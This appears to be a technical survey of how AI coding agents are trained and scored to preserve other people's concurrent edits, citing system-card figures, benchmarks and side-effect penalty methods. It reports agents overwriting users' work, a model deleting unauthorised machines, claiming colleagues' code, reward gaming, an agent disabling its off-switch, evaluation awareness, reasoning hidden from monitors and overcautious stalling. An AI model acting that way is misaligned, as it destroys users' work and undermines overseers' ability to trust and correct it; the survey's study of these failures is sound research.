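Newer models also have trouble with changes that nobody announces. *AdaExploreBench* (Wang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) gave agents a series of decisions governed by a hidden rule, which they could investigate by trying out cases. Partway through, without notice, one factor in the rule was replaced by another, and a second began to count in the opposite direction. On a scale where random choices score 0 and perfect ones 100, Gemini 3.8 Flash scored 67.3 and GPT-6 Sol 61.9. When asked to describe the rule before and after the change, they scored 63.7% and 47.6%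 for identifying what had changed. Across the eight models tested, keeping the rule fixed raised the average score by 6.2 points. The benchmark includes 1,000 training tasks, but the study doesn't test whether practising on them helps.

### Changed tools and data schemas

The environment can also change between tasks. *The World Won't Stay Still* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) presents PROEVOLVE, a system that produces successive versions of a simulated online shop or airline. It represents the environment as a graph whose nodes are kinds of data, such as a user's identifier or an order, and whose edges are relations between them and tools that lead from one to another. A language model proposes a change to the graph, and the system updates the tools, the data and their *schemas* (definitions of the fields in each record) to match.

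Each sequence begins with the original environment and changes it three times. The first change adds a capability, such as paying in instalments. The second adds shortcuts, such as a single tool that looks up everything a customer has bought. The third removes some tools or data. PROEVOLVE generated 50 sequences from a shop with 51 tools, giving 200 versions and 3,000 tasks. A smaller trial with the airline had 20 versions. Automatic tests found no faults in the tools of 96.0% of the shop versions and 86.7% of the airline versions, and the system discards faulty versions before building on them.

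Removing tools hurt most models' performance. GPT-5 completed 56% of task stages in the original shop, 77% after the shortcuts and 45% after the removals. With tools removed, it made 20.6 tool calls per task, up from 8.1 in the original, because it kept retrying tools that no longer existed. Giving agents a record of their work in earlier versions usually reduced their tool calls but didn't raise their success, and often lowered it, because the record described an environment that had since changed. Each version has its own tasks, which could explain some of the difference between versions, so the comparison is less controlled than Li and colleagues suggest.

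The tools that agents use often change, which can make the agents perform worse. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) followed 515 servers that offer tools to agents through MCP and found that 54.6% of the tools in their first versions had been changed or removed by the latest. When they simulated such changes, GPT-5.4's task score fell by 13.7% and Claude Sonnet 4.6's by 14.4%. Adding or modifying tools lowered scores, while removing redundant ones had almost no effect.

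A changed tool and a colleague's edit cause different problems for an agent. A new tool or schema changes P, the rules by which actions lead to results, usually for the whole task. This makes the agent's knowledge from training or earlier tasks outdated, but the agent often finds out from the tool's description or an error message, and then it only has to learn the new interface and carry on. A colleague's edit changes s, the current state, but not the rules, so the danger is a stale read, in which the agent relies on information from before the edit. Often no error appears, and the agent has to preserve the colleague's work as well as correct its own.

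An agent could therefore do well on PROEVOLVE and still overwrite a colleague's file. The two problems overlap when a colleague renames a database column while the agent is working, because queries then fail and the agent must also leave the new name in place.

### A commit at step 12 and a job at step 20

The designer can add background events to the tax example without connecting the container to anything real. The designer puts a test database in the container, along with a second repository that stands in for the team's server. A scheduled job updates the database's `tax_rates` table. Suppose an order costs $100 before a 20% discount and the tax rate is 8%. The tax should be $6.40, but the shop shows $8.00 because it ignores the discount.

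| Step | What happens | What the agent can see |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | The agent reads `discount()`, which returns a percentage | 20 |
| 10 | The agent looks up the tax rate | 8% |
| 12 | A colleague pushes a commit that makes `discount()` return cents | Nothing |
| 16 | The agent fixes the formula and adds a test that expects $6.40 | The test passes |
| 20 | The scheduled job raises the rate to 9% | Nothing |
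| 22 | The agent runs all the tests again | Its new test fails, with $7.20 instead of $6.40 |
| 27 | The agent fetches and merges the latest main branch | A clean merge, then a tax of −$152 |

At step 22, the agent should suspect the data as well as its own code, because it hasn't changed the formula since the test passed. Reading the table again would show the new rate. The agent should leave the table unchanged and give the test its own fixed rate, so that the test no longer depends on live data. Setting the rate back to 8% would also make the test pass, but it would undo the job's update, which other people may need.

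The commit is harder to notice because pushing it changes only the server's copy. The agent has to run `git fetch` to see it before finishing. The two changes are in different files, so they merge cleanly, but the agent's formula now treats 2,000 cents as 2,000%. The agent should read the colleague's commit, adapt its own formula to cents, run the tests again, and mention both events in its report. It shouldn't restore the old `discount()`, since other code in the commit may rely on the new one. If the agent tries to push to the main branch without fetching first, git will reject the push unless the agent forces it, and the rejection gives the agent a last chance to notice the commit.

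An event like this trains the agent only if the grade depends on it. If the trainer tests only the agent's patch on the original commit, as Amazon's does, the colleague's push doesn't affect the reward, and an agent that fetches the push and adapts to it could even fail. The designer has to apply the patch to the updated branch, write hidden tests that suit the new `discount()`, and check that the rate in the table is still 9%. Each event therefore needs its own changes to the verifier.

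### Seeds and replay

GRPO compares attempts with each other, so they should all face the same events. Suppose an agent succeeds in three of four attempts when nothing happens and in one of four when the commit arrives. If the commit arrives by chance in four of eight attempts, four attempts succeed and each scores +1. The one that succeeded despite the commit gets no more credit than the three that never faced it. If the commit arrives in all eight attempts, about two succeed and each scores +1.73.

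Computers generate random choices from a starting number called a *seed*, and the same seed always gives the same choices. A trainer can give all the attempts in a group the same seed, so that they share a schedule, and use different seeds for different groups. Froger and colleagues designed ARE to run identically from a given starting state and seed.

Attempts on the same schedule can still face different situations. If the commit arrives after ten minutes, a fast attempt may have already read `discount()` and be left with an outdated version, while a slow one may not have read it yet. Scheduling the commit by step count removes the effect of a slow server, but one attempt may still read the file at step 5 and another at step 15. Tying the commit to the agent's progress, for example two steps after it first reads `discount()`, gives every attempt the same problem. The designer can't do this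 for every event, because real colleagues don't wait for the agent to read a file.

Jung and colleagues measured how much results vary when the events are the same. They ran 50 Gaia2 scenarios seven times each on three versions of the event software. The events arrived in the same order, typically within a second of their scheduled times, but runs of the same scenario still ended differently. Results differed about as often between versions as within one version, so the variation came mainly from the agent and the judge.

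If a language model plays the colleague, a seed may not be enough to reproduce its actions, since the model reacts to what the agent does and may answer differently each time. The trainer can record the actions once and replay them, but a recorded edit may not fit the files in a later attempt. For example, the edit may change line 40 of `checkout.py` when the agent has already deleted that line. Skipping the edit removes the event from that attempt, while overwriting the file with the colleague's version would erase the agent's work. The replay can instead push a commit from the colleague's own copy of the code, where the recorded edit always applies.

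### Impossible tasks and noisier rewards

Random events can make a task impossible. The colleague's commit might delete the discount feature, or the job might lock the database until the rollout ends. If each of ten events has a 2% chance of making the task impossible, about 18% of schedules contain at least one such event. If all eight attempts share such a schedule, they all fail and score 0, which only wastes computing time. If each attempt has its own schedule, GRPO can penalise an attempt for bad luck, as it does when a simulated customer ruins one.

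Amazon's check that each task's reference patch passes would catch some impossible tasks, but a fixed patch can't react to events. The designer also needs a scripted solver that fetches, rereads and adapts, and should run it against every event schedule before training. A designer can keep some impossible tasks on purpose, as in Anthropic's environments that reward accepting failure, provided those tasks are labeled for the verifier.

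Even when every task is possible, events make success rarer. In Froger and colleagues' noise test on Gaia2, Claude Sonnet 4 passed 31.2% of scenarios without noise, 23.8% at the default level and 8.1% at the highest. The noise combines irrelevant events with tool failures, so the test can't separate their effects. If every task had the same chance of success, a group of eight attempts would contain no success 5% of the time at a 31.2% pass rate and 51% of the time at 8.1%. GRPO gets no training signal from a group in which every attempt fails, so the highest level would waste about half the computing. It makes sense to start with few events and add more as the agent improves.

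Simulating background activity needn't take much extra time. Jung and colleagues' scheduler lets time run normally while the agent works and skips ahead when nothing is happening. In another benchmark, it simulated 40 days of activity in a median of 5.9 hours, so a nightly job can run many times within one training task.

### Memorised schedules

If the commit always arrives at step 12 and the job always runs at step 20, an agent can get a high reward without learning to notice either. It could wait until step 21 before reading anything, or always run `git fetch` at step 13. Neither strategy would work if a colleague pushed at step 30, but the agent's training reward would rise just as it would if the agent had learned to check for changes.

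Varying when background events happen helps, because an agent that can't predict an event has to check before it acts. A commit that always follows the agent's first look at a file is still predictable, even if its step number changes. The designer should also vary what changes, and include many rollouts in which nothing does. Otherwise the agent may learn that every task contains a surprise and spend its time looking for one, or blame a colleague for its own mistakes.

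Testing on different data is only a partial check. *Population-Based Post-Training for Large Language Models* (2026) trains agents on Gaia2 and splits the scenarios by universe, with 458 for training, 153 for validation and 189 for testing, so an agent can't pass the test by remembering a particular person's contacts or emails. But all the universes use the same apps, and in the Adaptability scenarios the event always comes after the agent's report to the user, so an agent could learn that pattern in training and benefit from it in the test. A stricter test would also hold back some kinds of event from training. For example, an agent trained on commits and table updates might be tested with a colleague who edits a file in the agent's working tree.

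## Training agents to keep a user's concurrent edits

OpenAI trains its coding models in settings where a user edits the project's files while the agent is working on them. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (December 2025), released with the coding model GPT-5.2-Codex, presents this training as a remedy for the models' tendency to attempt actions that destroy data when they encounter a user's edits.

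OpenAI doesn't explain the tendency. One possible cause is training in private containers. Another is that agents misread other people's edits, as the second agent often did in the ParallACT experiments.

### Simulated conflicting edits

During reinforcement learning, a "user model", as OpenAI calls it, made edits that conflicted with the agent's work. The agent received positive reinforcement if it did not revert those edits during the rollout. In the tax example, the simulated user might raise the shipping fee in `checkout.py` just after the agent has edited the same file. The agent then runs `git diff` and finds a line it didn't write. If it discards the user's edit with `git reset --hard`, it doesn't receive the reinforcement.

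A reward that depends on whether the user's edit survives also covers git commands in the shell, which a harness's read-before-write check misses.

OpenAI has published only this outline. It doesn't specify whether the simulated user is a language model or a script, how often it makes edits, or how the reward for keeping those edits is weighted against the reward for solving the task. The weighting affects what the agent learns, because an agent can keep the user's edits by doing nothing. If keeping them earned as much as fixing the bug, an agent that did nothing would score as well as one that fixed the bug but wiped out the user's work.

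### Codex's instructions on conflicting edits

OpenAI trained GPT-5.3-Codex, released in February 2026, in the same way. OpenAI also added instructions to the Codex CLI, the version of Codex that runs in a terminal, telling the model to clarify conflicting edits with the user before proceeding. In the shop, the agent would stop and ask whether the new shipping fee was deliberate. The user can answer in a few seconds, and may have spent a morning on the edit.

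Unlike training, the instruction works only in a harness that includes it and only when someone is there to answer the agent. A developer who runs the same model in other software doesn't get the instruction. If the user leaves Codex working overnight, an agent that follows the instruction stops at the first conflict, and one that ignores it may destroy the user's edit. However, users can't read or adjust what a model learned in training as they can an instruction.

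### Undoing only the agent's own changes

A model that has learned to leave a user's edits alone still needs to undo its own work when the user asks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (March 2026) warns that destructive actions can be particularly common when agents revert files or clean up in a workspace that users or other agents are also changing. OpenAI therefore trained its agents to revert their own changes after long rollouts while protecting "implicit, simulated user work". "Implicit" probably means that nobody tells the agent which changes are the user's.

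OpenAI reports two scores for this skill. *Perfect reversion* appears to be the share of runs in which the agent removes all of its own changes and keeps the user's. *User work preserved* appears to be the share in which the user's changes survive, even if the agent doesn't remove all of its own. OpenAI doesn't publish the exact scoring rules, but these definitions fit its description and results.

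Suppose the agent and the user have each edited one line of `checkout.py`, neither has committed anything, and the user asks the agent to undo its work. The table shows three ways the agent might respond.

| | Taxable amount | Shipping fee | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last commit | `price` | `500` | | |
| Before the undo | `price - discount` (agent's edit) | `700` (user's edit) | | |
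| Agent restores the file from the last commit | `price` | `500` | No | No |
| Agent leaves the file as it is | `price - discount` | `700` | No | Yes |
| Agent reverses only its own line | `price` | `700` | Yes | Yes |

Restoring the whole file is tempting because it takes one short git command. Reversing one line follows the same principle as a good compensating action in a saga, which undoes one step without erasing changes others have made since.

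This is much harder late in a long rollout, because the agent's log may be incomplete. The agent may also have run a formatting tool that changed thirty files, including one that the user was editing.

### Scores up to GPT-5.5

*Destructive action avoidance* measures how well a model preserves a user's changes and avoids accidental destruction. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports it for four models, along with the two reversion scores. Higher is better for all three scores.

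| Model | Released | Avoidance | Perfect reversion | User work preserved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | December 2025 | 0.76 | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | February 2026 | 0.88 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | March 2026 | 0.86 | 0.18 | 0.53 |
| GPT-5.5 | April 2026 | 0.90 | 0.52 | 0.57 |

If the avoidance score is a share of runs, the failure rate fell from 24% to 10% in four months. It's hard to tell how much of that drop came from the simulated user. In December, OpenAI presented the avoidance test as a measure of whether the training had worked, and gave scores of 0.66 for GPT-5-Codex, 0.70 for GPT-5.1-Codex, 0.75 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and 0.76 for GPT-5.2-Codex. It didn't say whether any of the older models had received the same training. If GPT-5.1-Codex-Max hadn't, the score rose by only 0.01 after the training. If it had, the benefit may have come earlier, and it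 can't be isolated using these scores.

The biggest gain, 12 points, came between GPT-5.2-Codex and GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI trained both with the simulated user but added the Codex instructions only for the newer one. Some of the gain probably came from those instructions, although the two models also differ in other ways. OpenAI later acknowledged that it had evaluated earlier models with extra prompting meant to keep avoidance high.

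GPT-5.3-Codex had the second-highest avoidance score but the lowest reversion scores. In an ordinary task, an agent can protect the user's edits by staying away from them, but to undo its own work it must separate its edits from the user's. Practice at avoiding the user's edits evidently doesn't guarantee that an agent can separate them from its own.

The two reversion scores improved at different times. The score for preserving user work rose from 0.08 to 0.53 with GPT-5.4 Thinking, the first model for which OpenAI described the reversion training, while the score for perfect reversion rose mostly with GPT-5.5. If a perfect reversion requires the user's work to survive, GPT-5.4 Thinking also removed all of its own changes in about 34% of the runs in which it kept the user's, and GPT-5.5 did so in about 91%. GPT-5.5 was only slightly better than GPT-5.4 Thinking at preserving the user's work,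 which it still damaged in 43% of runs.

OpenAI describes these rollouts as long and challenging, so the rate in everyday use should be lower. Even so, a user would be wise to commit their own edits before asking an agent to undo a long session.

### GPT-5.6 and the combined measure

OpenAI released the three GPT-5.6 models, Sol, Terra and Luna, in July 2026. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) reports that OpenAI trained them to avoid overwriting other people's changes without extra prompts urging caution, while also making them more autonomous. To test this, the designers add user changes and data to the environment in ways meant to make the agent overwrite them.

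This time OpenAI reported two scores. The avoidance score was 0.88 for GPT-5.5, 0.83 for Sol, 0.81 for Terra and 0.73 for Luna. The combined score, which also requires the agent to do the task correctly, was 0.44 for both GPT-5.5 and Sol, 0.37 for Terra and 0.32 for Luna. Assuming both scores are shares of the same runs, subtracting the combined score from the avoidance score divides 100 runs into three outcomes.

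| Outcome in 100 runs | GPT-5.5 | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-5.6 Terra | GPT-5.6 Luna |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task correct, nothing overwritten | 44 | 44 | 37 | 32 |
| Task not correct, nothing overwritten | 44 | 39 | 44 | 41 |
| Something overwritten | 12 | 17 | 19 | 27 |

Avoidance alone can't distinguish a skilled agent from an overly cautious one. An agent that reads the files, detects a possible conflict and stops would score 1.0 on avoidance and 0 on the combined measure. Half of GPT-5.5's careful runs ended without a correct solution, so its avoidance score of 0.88 overstates how well it works alongside a user. Some of these failures may be due to the difficulty of reconciling a user's code with the task, which SWE-Touch also found.

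The combined score is also flawed, because it counts a failed task and a destroyed edit as equally bad. A user can repeat a failed task but may never recover uncommitted work that an agent overwrites. Sol and GPT-5.5 both scored 0.44, but Sol overwrote something in 17 runs out of 100 and GPT-5.5 in 12. Publishing both scores lets readers see the difference.

The comparison between Sol and GPT-5.5 is also uncertain. OpenAI doesn't say how many runs these scores are based on. With 100 runs per model, chance would produce a gap of five points or more about three times in ten. With 1,000, it would do so about once in 700 times. OpenAI also doesn't say whether GPT-5.5 had the extra cautious prompting when it scored 0.88. If it did and Sol didn't, Sol may have learned to protect edits better than GPT-5.5 does without that prompting.

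GPT-5.5's score had been 0.90 in April. OpenAI says it takes comparison scores from recent snapshots of its older models, so the scores can change between system cards. A gap of two points between models from different cards therefore means very little.

### GPT-6 Astra

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports related tests of the company's September 2026 flagship, but they don't continue the series above. The tasks are set in realistic workplace software, such as email, messaging and project management, with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complicated permissions. Astra's rate of destructive actions was 0.0%, compared with 2.9% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Both rates were 0.0% once OpenAI gave the models its confirmation policy, which sets out when to ask the user for approval. Written instructions removed most of the difference, as Qu and colleagues' statement of scope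 did.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) sums up these results by calling Astra significantly less likely than Sol to take potentially destructive actions, including ones that lose data. The description of the workplace tests doesn't mention anyone editing the same material as the agent, so the results provide little evidence about concurrent edits.

A later appendix on "dots", always-on agents that run on Astra, comes closer. In 49 test episodes, something changed partway through the task, such as the user withdrawing permission or narrowing what the agent was authorised to do. The dots passed 45, including all 17 in which the permission changed explicitly, and OpenAI considers the boundaries in the other four ambiguous. Passing all 17 is encouraging but still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 16%. These episodes test whether an agent notices changed instructions, which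 are easier to recognise than an unannounced edit to a file.

In another test, each dot completed a series of related tasks in one persistent environment, where the limits of its authority often changed without an explicit message. The share of samples with a moderate violation, such as editing a shared document more than the task required, rose from 8.6% with five intervening tasks to 19.7% with ten. OpenAI found no severe violations.

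OpenAI has released more models since, and OpenAI's *Deployment safety*, its index of system cards, includes one for GPT-6.1 Terra.

### Behaviour in real coding sessions

OpenAI also examined GPT-5.5 in a setting much closer to real work. It took coding sessions from inside the company, stopped each at a fixed point, and had GPT-5.4 Thinking and GPT-5.5 each continue from there. A simulator with access to the exact state of the codebase supplied the responses of any outside tools. A judge model picked the real transcript from a pair 52.5% of the time, barely above chance.

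GPT-5.5 behaved slightly worse than GPT-5.4 Thinking in several categories, though nearly all the problems were minor. One behaviour that increased significantly was acting as though existing work was its own, which could include claiming credit for a colleague's code or changing it without asking.

This is consistent with GPT-5.5's higher avoidance score because the two tests cover different situations. In training, the simulated user edits files during the rollout, so the agent can learn that an unexpected change to a file is a sign of another person. Work that was there before the agent started gives no such sign. An agent could learn to be careful with new edits and still treat everything it found at the start as its own, including a colleague's unfinished work from that morning in a shared working tree.

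Another incident that a simulated editor doesn't cover occurred during the internal deployment of GPT-5.6 Sol. A user had authorised the deletion of three named virtual machines. When Sol couldn't find those names in one part of the system, it chose three other machines without asking, killed the programs running on them and forcibly removed git worktrees. It later acknowledged that uncommitted work on one of the machines may have been lost, and it stopped when the user objected. Sol's mistake was to guess which machines the user meant, and it would have been a mistake even though nobody had edited a file that Sol was working on.

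OpenAI found that Sol took serious actions of this kind more often than GPT-5.5, although the rates remained low. It suspects that this is partly because Sol is more persistent at the highest reasoning settings, and it advises users to supervise the model during long coding sessions. A model trained to keep going may use a substitute when a machine is missing, when it should ask the user.

A second model might catch destructive plans by reading the agent's written reasoning. OpenAI tested this on runs in which an agent mishandled the injected user changes. Sol's plans were easier to detect because it described intended deletions more explicitly. OpenAI interprets this as better visibility, which does not necessarily mean more damage. But OpenAI found in September that Astra was less likely to include incriminating information in its reasoning, so a monitor that reads only the reasoning may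 become less useful.

### What the published scores leave open

OpenAI designs the injected edits, runs the tests and reports the results, and it has an interest in showing that its training works. Selective reporting is less of a concern because OpenAI has also published scores that got worse, such as Sol's. Outsiders can't examine the test cases, which is a larger problem.

The test edits may also be too similar to the training edits. If the same kind of simulated user made both, a model could learn that user's habits, just as an agent can memorise a schedule of background events. In its December account, OpenAI says its cybersecurity safety tests use data that doesn't overlap with the training set, but it doesn't say this about the destructive-action test. It also doesn't say whether the simulated user does things a real colleague might do, such as renaming a folder, switching branches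 or saving a file that doesn't yet compile.

Models may also behave better when they suspect a test. OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol sometimes reasoned about how it would be graded and did so more than GPT-5.5 on one set of evaluations. An edit that appears at the most awkward moment could look like a test.

The most useful missing evidence is a controlled comparison in which developers continue training two copies of the same model, one with the simulated user and one without, give both the same instructions, and test them on edits from a different source. OpenAI's descriptions of its training don't include such a comparison, and its successive models differ in too many ways to provide one. Anthropic came closer when it compared versions of Mythos 5 trained with and without extra environments.

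Anthropic has also disclosed related training in those environments, which reward an agent for accepting failure. OpenAI's training with a simulated user instead teaches the agent to protect the other person's work and, where possible, still finish its own. Anthropic's test of half-finished tasks resembles OpenAI's combined measure, but Anthropic doesn't describe it as including a user who edits the same files while the model works.

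## Scoring what an agent does to state it does not own

If a simulated user edits a file, the designer can check at the end that the edit is still there. But a real shared system holds thousands of files and rows that the agent should leave alone, and nobody can write a separate test for each.

As the tax example showed, an agent can destroy other people's data and still pass the task's tests, because those tests cover only what the task concerns. *The Verification Horizon* (2026), from Alibaba's Qwen team, points out that test-based rewards for coding typically evaluate only the final state of the repository.

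*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) measures how often agents reach the goal but also do damage. It calls this *collateral damage*, which includes the unauthorised changes that Qu and colleagues call overeager. For example, an agent may guess which email the user meant and send a message based on that guess. A check of the final state may accept the result, even though somebody has received a message the user may not have wanted. Across 11 models, 15.2% of 2,211 runs caused collateral damage, as did 12.8% of the runs that met the goal. The tasks contained traps, so these aren't everyday rates, but success was weak evidence that an agent had done no harm.

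### Allowing the required changes and penalising the rest

A *state diff* is the list of differences between two recorded states of a system. In the simplest form of state-diff scoring, the environment records the state before and after the agent works, allows the changes that the task requires and penalises all others.

*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) applies this to 224 tasks on replicas of four office services, including Slack and Google Calendar. The software copies the database tables before and after each run and sorts the differences into added, deleted and modified rows. Each task has a list of expected changes, with the kind of change, the table, conditions on the fields and the number of rows. In one task, the agent must find two copies of a text file, delete the misfiled one, and tag the other if it mentions Argentina. A run fails if it makes any change not on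 the list, except in fields the designers chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. Nine models passed between 29% and 76% of the tasks. These figures don't separate runs that missed the goal from runs that changed too much.

Unlike Gaia2's verifier, this method lets an agent take any route to the right result. But the list has to allow every acceptable result. An agent that sensibly made a backup before deleting the file would fail if the list didn't include backups. Comparing two snapshots also doesn't show what the agent read, or what it changed and then restored.

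Pysklo and colleagues criticise τ-bench for checking only the target state and missing changes elsewhere. This may be too strong, because if τ-bench compares the whole database with its single correct version, an unrelated change would also make the run fail. Some newer tests have no real database to compare. In *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward* (2026), a language model infers the state from the agent's tool calls, and another model judges whether the final state matches the expected one. This avoids building a working copy of every service, but a side effect affects the score only if the first model records it and the second detects it.

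### Five changed rows

Pysklo and colleagues give every run its own section of the database, so every difference must come from the agent. In a shared database, others can also change the data. Suppose the agent has to correct the tax on order 812 while a colleague and a scheduled job are using the same tables, and five rows have changed by the end. To identify the agent's changes, the environment returns to the starting state and replays the same events without the agent.

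| Row | Start | End | End of the replay | Cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Order 812, tax | $8.00 | $6.40 | $8.00 | Agent, required |
| Order 640, tax | $4.00 | $3.20 | $4.00 | Agent, side effect |
| Discount code SPRING | Active | Deleted | Active | Agent, side effect |
| Standard tax rate | 8% | 9% | 9% | Scheduled job |
| Order 815, city | Leeds | York | York | Colleague |

The simple version would attribute four side effects to the agent. The replay shows that two of the five rows changed anyway, so the agent made three changes, of which one was required and two are side effects.

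Comparing the end of the run directly with the end of the replay is safer than starting from the list of changed rows. Suppose the agent had also set the tax rate back to 8% to make a test pass. The rate would then be 8% at both the start and the end of the run, so the simple diff wouldn't list it. The replay ends at 9%, so the direct comparison would reveal the lost update.

The replay can give the wrong answer when other people react to what the agent did. Suppose the colleague notices the corrected tax on order 812 and refunds the customer $1.60. In the replay the tax stays wrong, so there is no refund, and the scorer counts the refund as a side effect. That seems unfair if the colleague made a reasonable decision. But if the agent had entered a wrong tax rate and the scheduled job had copied it into 400 invoices, those invoices should count against the agent, even though the job wrote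 them. Scoring by who wrote each row would count neither the refund nor the invoices against the agent, and scoring by replay would count both, so the designer has to decide which reactions count.

The colleague might also have corrected order 812 if the agent hadn't. The replay would then end with the right tax, and the comparison would not show the agent's required change. The scorer should therefore check the task itself against the required result and use the replay only for everything else.

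Random behaviour also causes scoring errors. Suppose a language model plays the colleague and edits a certain row in half of all runs, whatever the agent does. The run and an independent replay will differ on that row half the time. In a quarter of cases the scorer attributes the colleague's edit to the agent, and in another quarter it counts the agent as having prevented an edit that the colleague never tried to make. Replaying a fixed schedule of events removes this noise, but then the colleague doesn't react to anything.

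### Three baselines

Researchers studied this problem before language-model agents existed. A general form of the score is

reward = task reward − β × d(final state, baseline state)

The baseline is the state used for comparison, d measures how far the final state is from it, and β is the penalty per unit of d. If d counts the two side effects in the table and β is 0.2, the agent gets 1 − 0.2 × 2 = 0.6.

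Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, use this form but apply the penalty after every step. They explain β with two examples. A robot that can walk round a vase gains too little from the shorter path to justify breaking it. A robot that has to make an omelette must break eggs, and the reward for the omelette should outweigh the penalty. They tested different baselines in gridworlds, tiny simulated rooms where an agent moves one square at a time.

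The most obvious baseline is the starting state. In one gridworld, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person, and the agent only has to walk to a goal square. An agent with no penalty usually left the dish alone. When the penalty used the starting state as its baseline, with either of the two measures described below, the agent took the dish off the belt, because a person eating the sushi would have changed the world permanently. In the shop, the same penalty would encourage an agent to block the scheduled job or revert a colleague's edits. Penalising a simple state diff could therefore teach an agent the behaviour that OpenAI's simulated user is meant to train away.

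The inaction baseline is the state that would exist if the agent had done nothing throughout, as in the five-row example. Using it removes the agent's reason to interfere but can give the agent a reason to undo its task. In another gridworld, the agent earns a reward for taking a vase off a belt before the vase falls and breaks. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase differs from the baseline at every later step. Under some of the measures, the agent collected its reward and then put the vase back on the belt.

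That trick doesn't work against a verifier that grades only the final state, because undoing the tax fix would forfeit the reward. But the agent could still gain by undoing the consequences of a fix. Suppose it restarts the shop's crashed checkout and customers place 30 orders. Without the agent there would have been no orders, so deleting them would bring the database closer to the baseline.

The stepwise baseline is what would have happened if the agent had done nothing on just its latest step. Comparing against it penalizes each action once, when the agent takes it, and treats everything earlier as given. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) introduced this baseline in *Conservative Agency*, partly to allow for people's responses to the agent. They compared versions of their own method in five gridworlds, three of which are most relevant to baselines.

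| Penalty | Avoids bumping into a person | Lets a moving pallet reach a person | Leaves the rescued vase safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | Yes | Yes |
| Starting state | Yes | No | Yes |
| Inaction | Yes | Yes | No |
| Stepwise | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The stepwise version needs more computing. An action can have delayed effects, such as a deletion scheduled for midnight, so the scorer has to simulate the environment forward both with and without the action. In a predictable environment, one simulation from each state the agent passes through is enough, but a task with 100 tool calls would still need about 101 simulations, compared with one for the inaction baseline.

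Doing nothing can also be a poor standard of comparison. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a car on a winding road. If the driver does nothing, the car crashes, so spilling coffee in the car is not penalized when compared with doing nothing. An agent halfway through converting the orders table is in a similar position, because stopping there might leave the shop broken.

### Relative reachability and attainable utility

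Counting changed rows treats a corrected spelling and a deleted customer alike. Krakovna and colleagues instead measure which states the agent can still bring about. Let R(s; x) be how easily the agent can get from state s to state x, from 0 (impossible) to 1. *Relative reachability* compares the current state s with the baseline b over all N possible states:

d(s, b) = (1/N) Σ_x max(R(b; x) − R(s; x), 0)

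Suppose a folder holds three uncommitted files, each of which the agent can delete but not restore. At the start, the agent can reach all eight possible states. After one deletion it can reach four, so d is 0.5. After two it can reach two, so d is 0.75. A cruder measure, based only on whether the agent can return to the baseline, gives the maximum penalty of 1 for the first deletion and nothing extra for the others. If git holds copies of the files, the agent can restore them and d is 0, unless the designer counts states that take longer to reach as less reachable.

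Twenty such files would have over a million states and about a trillion pairs of states. Krakovna and colleagues acknowledge that the exact measure isn't practical beyond gridworlds and suggest using a set of representative states.

*Attainable utility preservation*, the method of Turner and colleagues, replaces states with goals. The designer supplies some auxiliary goals that aren't part of the task. Q_i(s, a) is the reward the agent could collect for goal i if it took action a now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. The penalty compares a with doing nothing, written ∅:

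reward = task reward − λ × Σ_i |Q_i(s, a) − Q_i(s, ∅)| / Σ_i Q_i(s, ∅)

Here λ has the same role as β. Suppose two auxiliary goals are worth 6 and 4 if the agent does nothing, and 1 and 4 if it empties a table. The penalty for emptying it is 5/10, multiplied by λ. Even five randomly generated goals were enough in the gridworlds, because an action that ruins one goal tends to ruin many.

The formula penalises both gains and losses in ability. Turner and colleagues included gains because an agent that prevents its own shutdown can achieve more than one that is switched off. A version that counted only losses let the agent disable its off-switch. In the shop, counting gains would also discourage an agent from giving itself administrator rights it didn't need.

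Both measures concern what the agent can do. If the agent locks a colleague out of a file that it can still open, its own options hardly change, although the colleague's work stops.

### Rewarding other people's ability to reach their goals

Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues (2021), in *Be Considerate*, add other people's prospects to the agent's reward. When the agent finishes in state s′, its last reward becomes

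α₁ × r₁ + γ × α₂ × Σ_V P(V) × V(s′)

The agent's own reward is r₁, and γ discounts future reward. Each V is a guess at how much reward others could obtain from s′, and P(V) is the probability that the guess is correct. The weights α₁ and α₂ set how much the agent's own reward and the reward available to others count, so an agent with α₂ = 0 is trained only on its own reward.

The main tests used a gridworld in which two agents each need the only key to a workshop. In one experiment both agents acted at the same time, so the formula gave the first agent a share of the second's reward at every step. The second agent followed a fixed policy. Each agent lost 1 point per step.

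| Weight on the second agent (α₂) | What the first agent does | First agent | Second agent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Below 0.011 | Leaves with the key | −24 | −123 | −147 |
| 0.011 to 1 | Returns the key on its way out | −25 | −33 | −58 |
| Above 1 | Lets the other go first | −33 | −25 | −58 |

If the first agent returns the key, it loses 1 point and saves the second agent 90, so returning it is worthwhile once α₂, the weight the first agent gives to the second agent's points, exceeds 1/90, or about 0.011. If it lets the second agent go first, it loses 8 points and saves the second agent 8, which is worthwhile only when α₂ exceeds 1. A very small weight was enough to prevent nearly all of the harm.

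Giving another agent's interests too much weight can create new harm. In another example, one agent owns a garden on the shortest path to an exit. An agent that gives this owner a weight of 10 takes a penalty of 50 to build a fence round the garden, and a third agent then has to take a longer route. One variant of the formula gives no credit for improving others' prospects beyond their starting level, so the agent has less reason to meddle.

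The approach needs a good guess at what others want, and Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues leave open how to obtain one. Different people's rewards may also not be on the same scale, and an agent that expects a penalty at the end may avoid finishing. *Towards Empathic Deep Q-Learning* (2019) uses a simpler method: the agent estimates another's reward by imagining itself in the other's place, which works only if the two value some of the same things.

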